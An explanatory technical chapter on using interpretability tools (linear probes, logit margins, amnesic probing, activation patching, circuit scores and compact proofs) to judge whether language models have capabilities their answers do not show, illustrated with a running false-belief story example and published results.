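The score now measures only what the activations add to B, and it does not penalize them for leaving out what B already has. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when measured with ordinary subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the part that can be predicted from the word itself had faded.

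The evaluator can choose B to suit her question. The difference measures what the activations add beyond word order if B records which cupboard the story mentions first, or beyond the output if B is the model's logit margin. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tested the reverse by adding the model's probability for each sentence to a probe for grammaticality. The probe barely improved, so the activations already contained most of what the probability could contribute, but this result does not show whether they contain more than the probability.

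### Facts that models recognize but don't produce

Probes have often found information in activations that is missing from the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions work in which probes recovered the right answer when a model had given a false one. To measure how common this is, researchers need a definition of knowledge that applies equally to activations and output.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge by how answers are ranked. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collect a set of answers and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output or from a probe. If a probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output, the paper describes the model as having hidden knowledge.

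They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these questions because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if the model had never given it.

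Three scores were based on the model's output. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted this probability for the answer's length. The third was the probability that the model would reply "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to 2,000 other questions.

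One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. Ranking by probability put 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order, ranking by the "True" score put 5, and ranking by the probe put all 8.

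The probe did better than the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40 percent higher on average, so if the best output score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70 percent correctly. The increase was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best output score was always the probability of replying "True", so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

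For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where the model produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the standard answer a probability below 1 percent. Sampling many answers and picking the best is therefore of limited use, because the correct answer may never be sampled. Choosing with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, and would have raised it to 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

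Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the activations would contain the relevant knowledge. They used the model's first answer as the correct example and got an incorrect one by random sampling. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the answer that the model is most likely to produce, but that wouldn't explain the 9 percent of cases where the probe gave higher scores to answers that the model almost never produces. The comparison still favors the probe somewhat, because only the probe used labeled examples.

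The result also depends on what "can do" means. On those 9 percent of questions, the model can recognize the right answer when given it, at least internally, but it didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. Recognition may be the capability that matters if an evaluator is worried about users who already have a list of candidate answers.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. It had to answer YES or NO. There were 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and each invalid one differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model was right exactly half the time because it answered YES to all 1,200.

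A probe trained on the other logical structures distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 (95 percent interval 0.950 to 0.976). Villuri and colleagues checked the logit margin (the score for YES minus the score for NO) before concluding that the knowledge was hidden. Its AUC was 0.887. The model usually gave valid conclusions a larger margin than invalid ones, but all the margins were positive, so it always answered YES.

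For example, a valid conclusion might have a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one a margin of 2.4. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero. With a threshold of 2.93 instead of zero, it would get both right. Villuri and colleagues estimated this threshold from 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, again in rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent without access to the model's activations. They could also set the threshold without labels, by placing it at the median margin, because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Accuracy was again 81.0 percent.

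Better prompting had much the same effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 81.4 percent. The examples lowered the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly the threshold, and left the order of the margins largely unchanged. When the model could reason at length before answering, it scored 90.2 percent, about the same as the probe.

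The probe's score of 0.964 overstates how well the model follows the logic, because some invalid conclusions are implausible whatever the premises are. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe, it still scored 0.817. The fairest test uses invalid conclusions that swap who did what to whom, so they contain the same words as the valid ones. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, which is good evidence that the model uses the premises to judge the conclusion.

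The larger models in the same family did not have the threshold problem:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model answers freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B and 4B models score equally on logic by both the margin and the probe. The 8B model scores lower on the free answers, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and it was right in 93.7 percent of the others.

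In this task, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output scores. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 and 0.008 in the larger ones. Still, on the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63.4 percent of the time.

Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options. Across 90 such combinations in five models, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. So when a model's score changes with the prompt, the prompt may be shifting the threshold without affecting the model's ability. A threshold learned with one phrasing carried over only partly to others, so an evaluator has to estimate it again for each prompt.

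Correcting the threshold doesn't help when the margin ranks conclusions in the wrong direction. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC that close to zero means the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, apparently because the model had confused which letter stood for which verdict.

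### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to sort cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance. If the margin has a high AUC, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold or a better prompt should repair its answers. If the probe has a high AUC but the margin's AUC is near 0.5, the verdict is concealed, meaning that the model computes it but the scores for the possible answers don't reflect it. Only access to the internals would help in that case. If both AUCs are near 0.5, the verdict is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can read. "Concealed" doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything on purpose, which would take other evidence to establish.

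The method was also tested on a task that the model was likely to fail, because a method that always found hidden knowledge would be useless. An ant starts at a known point and makes several moves, such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a given final position is right. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct, and a probe that saw only the position got an AUC of 0.500, which is chance. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe on activations had 0.581, so the method found little hidden knowledge.

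On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had computed part of the answer, but most of that was missing from its output scores. The 0.118 gap is larger than in the logic task, so even within the same paper, the finding that output scores contain nearly everything does not hold for every task.

Gekhman and colleagues' results also look more like concealment than miscalibration. They compared the probe with the model's probability of replying "True", an output score much like the margin, and the probe still did better. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their ranking. Recalling an obscure fact may differ from checking an argument whose premises are all in the prompt. Both studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and neither shows how large the gap is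 in the leading models of 2026.

"Absent" is the least certain of the three verdicts. A probe reads one layer and one token position at a time, before the model has written out any reasoning. A model that fails to track six moves internally might manage it by writing out each step. A negative result therefore shows only that this probe found nothing under these conditions, not that the model lacks the ability.

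### When the text gives the answer away

A YES or NO answer has no room for clues to whether it is correct. Many probing studies instead let the model write freely and train a probe to predict whether what it wrote is correct. Villuri and colleagues also did this, asking models to write the conclusion themselves. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten simple properties of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

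When the answers were graded by keyword matching, the simple classifier got an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two language models graded the answers more carefully, the simple classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points on the 4B model. The models being tested tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the probe may have detected only errors that were already obvious from the text.

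The grading also created a false signal. Keyword matching marked 15.7 percent of the answers correct, but the stricter standard marked only 5.5 percent correct. Whether an answer contains certain keywords depends partly on its length and style, which activations encode. A probe can learn to predict the flawed grades from length and style, even on new types of problem, so holding out whole types does not catch this error.

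Probes that read the activations before the model started writing did no better. A classifier given only features that indicate the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of them. Villuri and colleagues claim only that this kind of experiment can't show that the activations contain knowledge when a model writes freely, not that they contain none.

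### What to compare a probe with

Before concluding that a probe has found an ability the model's answers didn't show, an evaluator should compare the probe with the model's own output scores and with a classifier that sees only the text. The output scores come first because they take little compute to get, and an outside evaluator can sometimes get them without access to the activations.

For the Maxi stories, she always computes the margin as the score for "blue" minus the score for "green", and checks how well it separates the stories in which Maxi believes the object is in the blue cupboard from the others. She also trains a classifier on features of the text, such as which cupboard the story mentions first, and tests it on the same held-out plots as the probe.

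Suppose the probe gets an AUC of 0.93. If the margin gets 0.90 and the text classifier 0.55, the model distinguishes the two beliefs in its output, and the score of 52 probably reflects a bad threshold. She should correct the threshold and rescore the answers. If the text classifier gets 0.92, the wording of the stories reveals the answer, and she needs to rewrite them. If the margin and the text classifier both get about 0.55, the model encodes something about Maxi's belief that neither its output nor the wording explains, and it is worth testing whether the model uses it.

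## Testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can find Maxi's belief in the activations even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Each layer modifies the vectors it receives and passes them on, so information from the input text can reach the last layer without affecting the answer. To learn whether the model uses the information, the evaluator has to change that information in the activations and see what happens to the output.

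### Information that cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks on a task for which they knew tense would be useless. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and both sentences in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense never varied. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

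They then probed both sets of networks for tense, and the probes did about equally well. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8 percent accurate on networks trained on the past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent accurate on those trained on the ordinary pairs, where guessing would get 50 percent. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent, but it was still nearly the same for both kinds of training. In a separate experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had networks classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer, and a probe could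 still identify which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. Current language models are far larger than any of these networks, so they can probably retain a lot of it.

High probe accuracy also doesn't show where in a model to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used a probe to tell two tasks apart in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. The probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers because the tasks used different words, but the causal effect of intervening was concentrated around layer 5.

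### Removing a property

Amnesic probing removes a property from the activations and measures what the model loses. The evaluator first trains a linear probe for Maxi's belief, which gives her a list of weights w. She then removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.

That probe now gives the same output for every story. A new probe may still find the belief along another direction, so she trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Finally, she runs the rest of the model on the edited activations and compares its answers with the original ones.

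To test whether BERT uses a piece of information when it predicts words, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed the directions that encode it from BERT's last layer. Before the removal, BERT got about 94 percent of the words right, since it could see them in the input. As a control, the paper also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after random removal |
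|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing the directions that encode it did far more damage than removing random ones. Probes could also find phrase boundaries easily, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weaker. They removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

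A second control checked whether the damage came from losing the property itself or from losing something correlated with it. This control gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7 percent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. Some of the recovery may come from the retraining itself.

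A loss shows that the removed directions mattered, but not necessarily that the property did. After removing Maxi's belief, the evaluator should check that the model can still give the chocolate's real location and that a probe for that location still works.

If removing the property changes nothing, the model may not use it, or may have used it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. The property may also survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't find. And a model that scores 52% on a test with two options is already near chance, so its score can barely fall even if the model uses the property. The evaluator should look for changes in the logit margin and also try the removal on tasks the model does well.

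A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) describes a study of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of outputs. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. The direction of a probe's weights therefore doesn't show which features the model relies on.

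### Swapping activations between two stories

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another input. The evaluator could write two versions of a story that differ in one word: Maxi is either "away" or "watching" when somebody moves the chocolate. She runs the model on the "away" version and saves its activations. Then she runs it on the "watching" version and overwrites the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. She checks whether this shifts the margin toward the blue cupboard, and repeats the test at other layers and tokens to find where the difference between the stories affects the answer.

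Researchers often report the share of the difference that a patch restores:

(m_patched − m_watching) / (m_away − m_watching),

where m is the logit margin. If the margin is 2.0 in the "away" version, −1.0 in the "watching" version and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference.

The choice of prompts determines what a researcher can find with activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language. Patching is more precise than ablation because it leaves in place whatever the two prompts have in common, but the result applies only to the kinds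 of prompts tested.

The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from a story that the model answers correctly into a corrupted version tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the corrupted version into the correct one tests whether the original activations were necessary. Suppose the answer requires one component that registers Maxi's absence and another that retains the old location, and the corrupted story disrupts both. Restoring either component alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still disrupted, but disrupting either one breaks a correct answer. If instead either component can produce the answer by itself, restoring one is enough and disrupting one has no effect. An evaluator who swaps in only one direction could miss components in either case.

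Backup components are a common reason for misleading null results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 percent of the original effect. If a component adds 2.0 to the margin, removing it might lower the margin by only 0.6, which may not change the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation across several model families and sizes after ablating single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The amount varied a lot between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected. The evaluator can look for backups by disrupting several components at once.

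Positive results can also mislead. An intervention may produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, and the output may change only because later layers respond to them erratically. Replacing activations with zeros carries this risk because zero is an arbitrary value. Patching reduces the risk because each inserted activation comes from a real input, although the combination may still be unusual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect can change which parts of a model seem important.

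*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two controls. One patches the same attention heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

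### A value that the model encodes but doesn't report

Patching is harder to apply to a model that fails, because there may be no run with a correct answer to copy activations from. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using a task that small models can do when the prompt is easy enough. The prompt assigns a word to each of two variables, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, and later asks for the first variable's word. Filler text separates the assignments from the question, and in the difficult version it repeats the wrong word 12 times. There are about 50 candidate words, so guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time.

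With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 percent of the difficult prompts correctly. In 64 percent of its errors it named a wrong candidate, and in the rest it produced something that wasn't a candidate. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer and tested it on new prompts where the model had named a wrong candidate. The probe recovered the right word in 73.9 percent of them.

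That was the best of four conditions:

| What the model has to report | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model named a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first variable | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Value of the first variable | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of a variable that changes | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of a variable that changes | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

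All four results are well above chance, but the model's output scores may also have contained much of this information. The last layer is one step from those scores, and the right word could often have been the model's second choice. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, measures the gap between encoding and output by subtracting the accuracy of the model's Yes/No answers from the probe's accuracy. A misplaced threshold can also produce this gap, as it did in the small Qwen model that always answered YES.

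With two cupboards instead of 50 words, an evaluator could also create a gap by accident. If she trained a probe only on stories the model got wrong, the probe could detect which cupboard the model was about to name and predict the other one. It would be right every time without reading Maxi's belief. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) found a similar flaw in an experiment on whether models represent the paths they don't choose, because a probe that identified the chosen path could infer the other by elimination. When Sion matched the tests to block such shortcuts, the probe got 52.1 percent, not clearly better than guessing. Karim and colleagues trained their probe on prompts the model got right as well as ones it got wrong.

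Karim and colleagues also tested where the computation went wrong. They copied activations from prompts with random filler, which the models could answer, into prompts that repeated the wrong word. Copying the activations of some late attention layers moved the margin toward the right answer, while copying those of some late feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) moved it away. No single layer restored more than 36 percent of the difference, so the failure probably involves several parts of the model.

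Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model could therefore follow the format and report a nearby value. But the restatements gave it new copies of the answer, so this result doesn't show that it could have used the copy it already had.

### What philosophers require of a representation

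Philosophers have a similar reason not to rely on correlation alone. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. For Maxi's belief, they would be:

- The activations carry information about his belief.
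- The model is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the model to behave robustly in matters that involve his belief, including when details of the story change.
- The activations play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

Yetman argues that if a simple linear probe can decode the information, a much more complex network should be able to exploit it. That makes the second condition fairly easy to meet. But a later layer that could learn to read Maxi's belief might never have learned to, which is why the third and fourth conditions require interventions.

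None of the conditions requires the model to succeed. Someone who reads a map upside down will get lost, but where they end up still depends on the map. A model that reliably names the wrong cupboard may still represent Maxi's belief, and if so, altering that representation should change its answers.

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, satisfies all four conditions. Nanda and colleagues, as Yetman describes, trained a probe to read from the model's activations which player held each square. When they added a vector that changed one square from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that fit the altered board. Late in the game, however, the model often computed its next move before it computed the board state, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

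Yetman compares this account with an earlier one by Harding, who says that a state represents something only relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps explain all of a driver's trips through the city, not just one. This is a good reason to define representation more broadly, but Harding's definition is more useful to an evaluator, because she wants to know whether the model uses Maxi's belief to predict where he will look. Evidence that the model uses the belief in some other task would not show that it does so here.

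### Four grades of use

Calling information "used" or "unused" hides differences that matter for a capability claim. If the evaluator finds Maxi's belief in the activations but the model still fails her test, the belief could fall into any of these grades:

| Grade | What she would find | What it suggests about the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | Altering the belief changes nothing in any task she tries. | The probe's result does not count in the model's favor. |
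| Used for another task | Altering it changes, say, what Maxi says when the model continues the story, but not where the model says he will look. | The model has part of the ability, and may lack the step from belief to action. |
| Used only under some prompts | Altering it changes the answer with one prompt but not with another. | The model has the ability under the first prompt, if its answers there are also right. |
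| Usable after a little training | No prompt she tries works, but after light fine-tuning the model answers correctly and altering the belief changes its answers. | The model may be close to having the ability, which matters if others can train it. |

The hardest claim to establish is that the model never uses the information. An evaluator can't try every task, and backup components may hide the effect of an intervention, so she can say only that she found no use of the information in the tasks and prompts she tested.

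The third grade may be common. Removing information about where phrases end did no harm to BERT when it could see the words. When it had to guess hidden words, the same kind of removal lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect is small, but a researcher who ran only the first test could have concluded that BERT doesn't use the information. Othello-GPT's reliance on the board also changes during the game. An evaluator who finds no use with her first prompt should therefore repeat the intervention with other prompts before she moves the information to a lower grade.

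For the last grade, she needs to know whether fine-tuning taught the model to use information it already had or taught it the whole task. As Jain and colleagues did with plot twists, she can give the same training to a comparison model, here one in which probes don't find Maxi's belief. If her own model improves much faster, the encoded belief may have helped it learn, although other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

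### Predicting the response to more training

It would save work if an evaluator could tell from a model's activations and weights how it would respond to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested a version of this idea on one-layer transformers learning modular addition. Truong took checkpoints, which are copies of the networks saved at different points in training, and continued training each one with and without a brief change that tripled weight decay, a setting that pushes weights toward zero, for 200 steps.

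The response was a stable property of a checkpoint. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in how much the change affected the error on test problems, and differences between repeated runs accounted for the other 7 percent. After 2,000 steps, the share from differences between checkpoints had fallen to 53 percent.

Truong then computed 15 measures of each checkpoint from its weights, activations and gradients (the directions in which training was pushing the weights). These measures helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more strongly than the average for its training run, even after accounting for the size of the weights and the error on training and test problems. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was between 0.33 and 0.46.

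The measures predicted a network's response relative to its own history, but they did not clearly help match checkpoints from different training runs that would respond alike. Adding them reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1 percent. But when Truong shuffled the part of the measures that weight size and error couldn't explain, 30 percent of the shuffled versions reduced it at least as much.

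This is limited evidence about language models. The networks were tiny, a brief change in weight decay differs from fine-tuning on a new task, and the prediction within runs came from data Truong also used to develop the method. But it is a reason not to assume that two models with similar probe scores will learn the Maxi task equally fast. If the evaluator's claim allows light fine-tuning, she should fine-tune a copy of the model and measure the result.

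## Using circuits and features as measures of a capability

Probes and activation patching each test only part of the computation that leads from the Maxi story to the answer "cupboard". A complete circuit would cover every step. An evaluator who knows the circuit for a task can check how much of it works, even in a model that gives wrong answers. One of the most complete examples is the circuit for modular addition, the task in Truong's experiment.

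### A network that learned to add before its answers showed it

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but kept failing on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

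From the weights and activations of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it adds by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock. It turns each number a into an angle wa and represents the cosine and sine of that angle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the clock hand goes around as a runs from 0 to 113. The network then gets the angle of the sum from two trigonometric identities:

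cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

One frequency would not be enough. With k = 1, the right answer, 37, would score 1 and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network therefore adds waves with five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If the five waves had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

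Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, which is the penalty a network gets for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so they had only been adding noise.

The researchers then used two measures based on these frequencies to retrace the network's training. The restricted loss keeps only the parts of the logits that come from the five frequencies, so it shows how well the adding mechanism does alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those parts removed. Removing them should ruin the answers that the network gets by adding but not the memorized ones, which should be spread over many frequencies.

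| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

By epoch 9,000, the excluded loss had been rising for thousands of epochs, so the network was increasingly relying on addition even for pairs it had once memorized. An evaluator who tested it then would still have concluded that it couldn't add. What remained of the memorized answers was spoiling its results on new pairs. The restricted loss kept falling after epoch 9,400, though, so the mechanism had not reached its full strength before the test results improved.

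Quantities like these are called progress measures, because they change gradually as a mechanism forms and can do so before the behavior changes. They have a serious drawback for evaluators. Nanda and colleagues learned which five frequencies to look for by studying the finished network, so nobody could have computed either loss at epoch 5,000 without knowing how training would end. The researchers also could not predict when the jump would come.

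Barez and colleagues say that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behavior is retrospective in this way. They cite similar findings in language models. In one study, attention heads that follow grammatical structure appeared before the models improved on a grammar benchmark, and suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while the models' factual knowledge seemed to have stopped growing.

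### Turning a circuit into a score

The restricted loss measures what a circuit can do alone, and the excluded loss measures what the network can do without it. Barez and colleagues give general versions of both. Let M be a model's average performance on a task, such as its average logit margin toward the right answer. Then:

sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole model)

necessity = 1 − M(model without the circuit) / M(whole model)

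To run the circuit alone, a researcher replaces the activations of everything outside it with reference values, for example from a corrupted prompt. To run the model without the circuit, she replaces the circuit's activations instead. Neither score shows how often the circuit does anything, so she also needs its effect on each input x, where m is the margin:

effect(x) = m(x) − m(x without the circuit)

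Coverage is the share of inputs on which the size of this effect reaches some threshold.

Suppose the evaluator has found a circuit that tracks Maxi's belief, and it runs only when a story ends with a question, such as "Where will Maxi look?" Only 4 of her 100 stories do. The other 96 end with an unfinished sentence, "Maxi will look in the", and there the model guesses. It gets all 4 of the first kind right and 48 of the second, which makes 52. The average margins toward the right answer are:

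| | 4 stories ending with a question | 96 other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Model without the circuit | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Circuit alone | 2.6 | 0.0 |

On the four stories, necessity is 1 − 0.2/3.0, or 93 percent, and sufficiency is 2.6/3.0, or 87 percent. Over all 100 stories, the three averages are 25 times smaller, but the ratios between them are the same, so both scores are just as high. Only the coverage of 4 percent shows that the circuit rarely runs. Removing the circuit would lose only about two right answers in 100, so accuracy would not reveal it.

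The evaluator can now test her explanation for the low score by rewriting the 96 stories to end with a question. If the model then gets 93 of them right, it has the ability under a slightly different prompt. If it still guesses, either she was wrong about what triggers the circuit or the circuit handles only something peculiar to those four stories. Four stories are too few to show that a circuit is intact, so she should write more like them before trusting the two high scores.

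All these formulas become unreliable when the model fails on every input. They divide by the whole model's average margin, so when that margin is close to zero, small errors produce huge or negative scores. A circuit score therefore requires at least some inputs on which the mechanism runs.

Real circuits also rarely score high on every criterion. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior, because models spread computations over redundant parts and handle unusual cases outside the circuit. A circuit may score low on necessity only because a redundant part took over when the circuit was ablated. As with other ablations, the evaluator should also ablate random sets of components of the same size and check that the model can still give the chocolate's real location.

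### Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy

Circuit scores are averages over the inputs that an evaluator tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a model's mechanism to prove its minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They could run all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences, so they knew that the models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

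The mechanism is simple. The model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a model's weights and compute a number b, along with a mathematical argument that the following holds for any model of this type:

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

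For the proof, the program gives the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out whatever values would hurt accuracy most, and counts an answer as right only if it is still right with those values. A good explanation leaves little out, so the accuracy that the proof guarantees stays close to the true accuracy.

The proofs that take the least computation to check require the most understanding of the model. One proof greatly reduces the number of cases to check by using the fact that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets the program group many smaller numbers together and check only the worst case.

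| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check groups of numbers, with a better way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check groups of numbers, adding worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice as much. When a program finds the worst case for two parts of the model separately, the same input number may be 5 in one and 60 in the other, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues knew which parts barely respond to which numbers, so they could rule out many of these contradictions. They also found that when one of their simplifications fitted a model's weights more closely, the guarantee was tighter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)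 therefore uses the method to grade explanations from any source, and counts an explanation as better if it leads to a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

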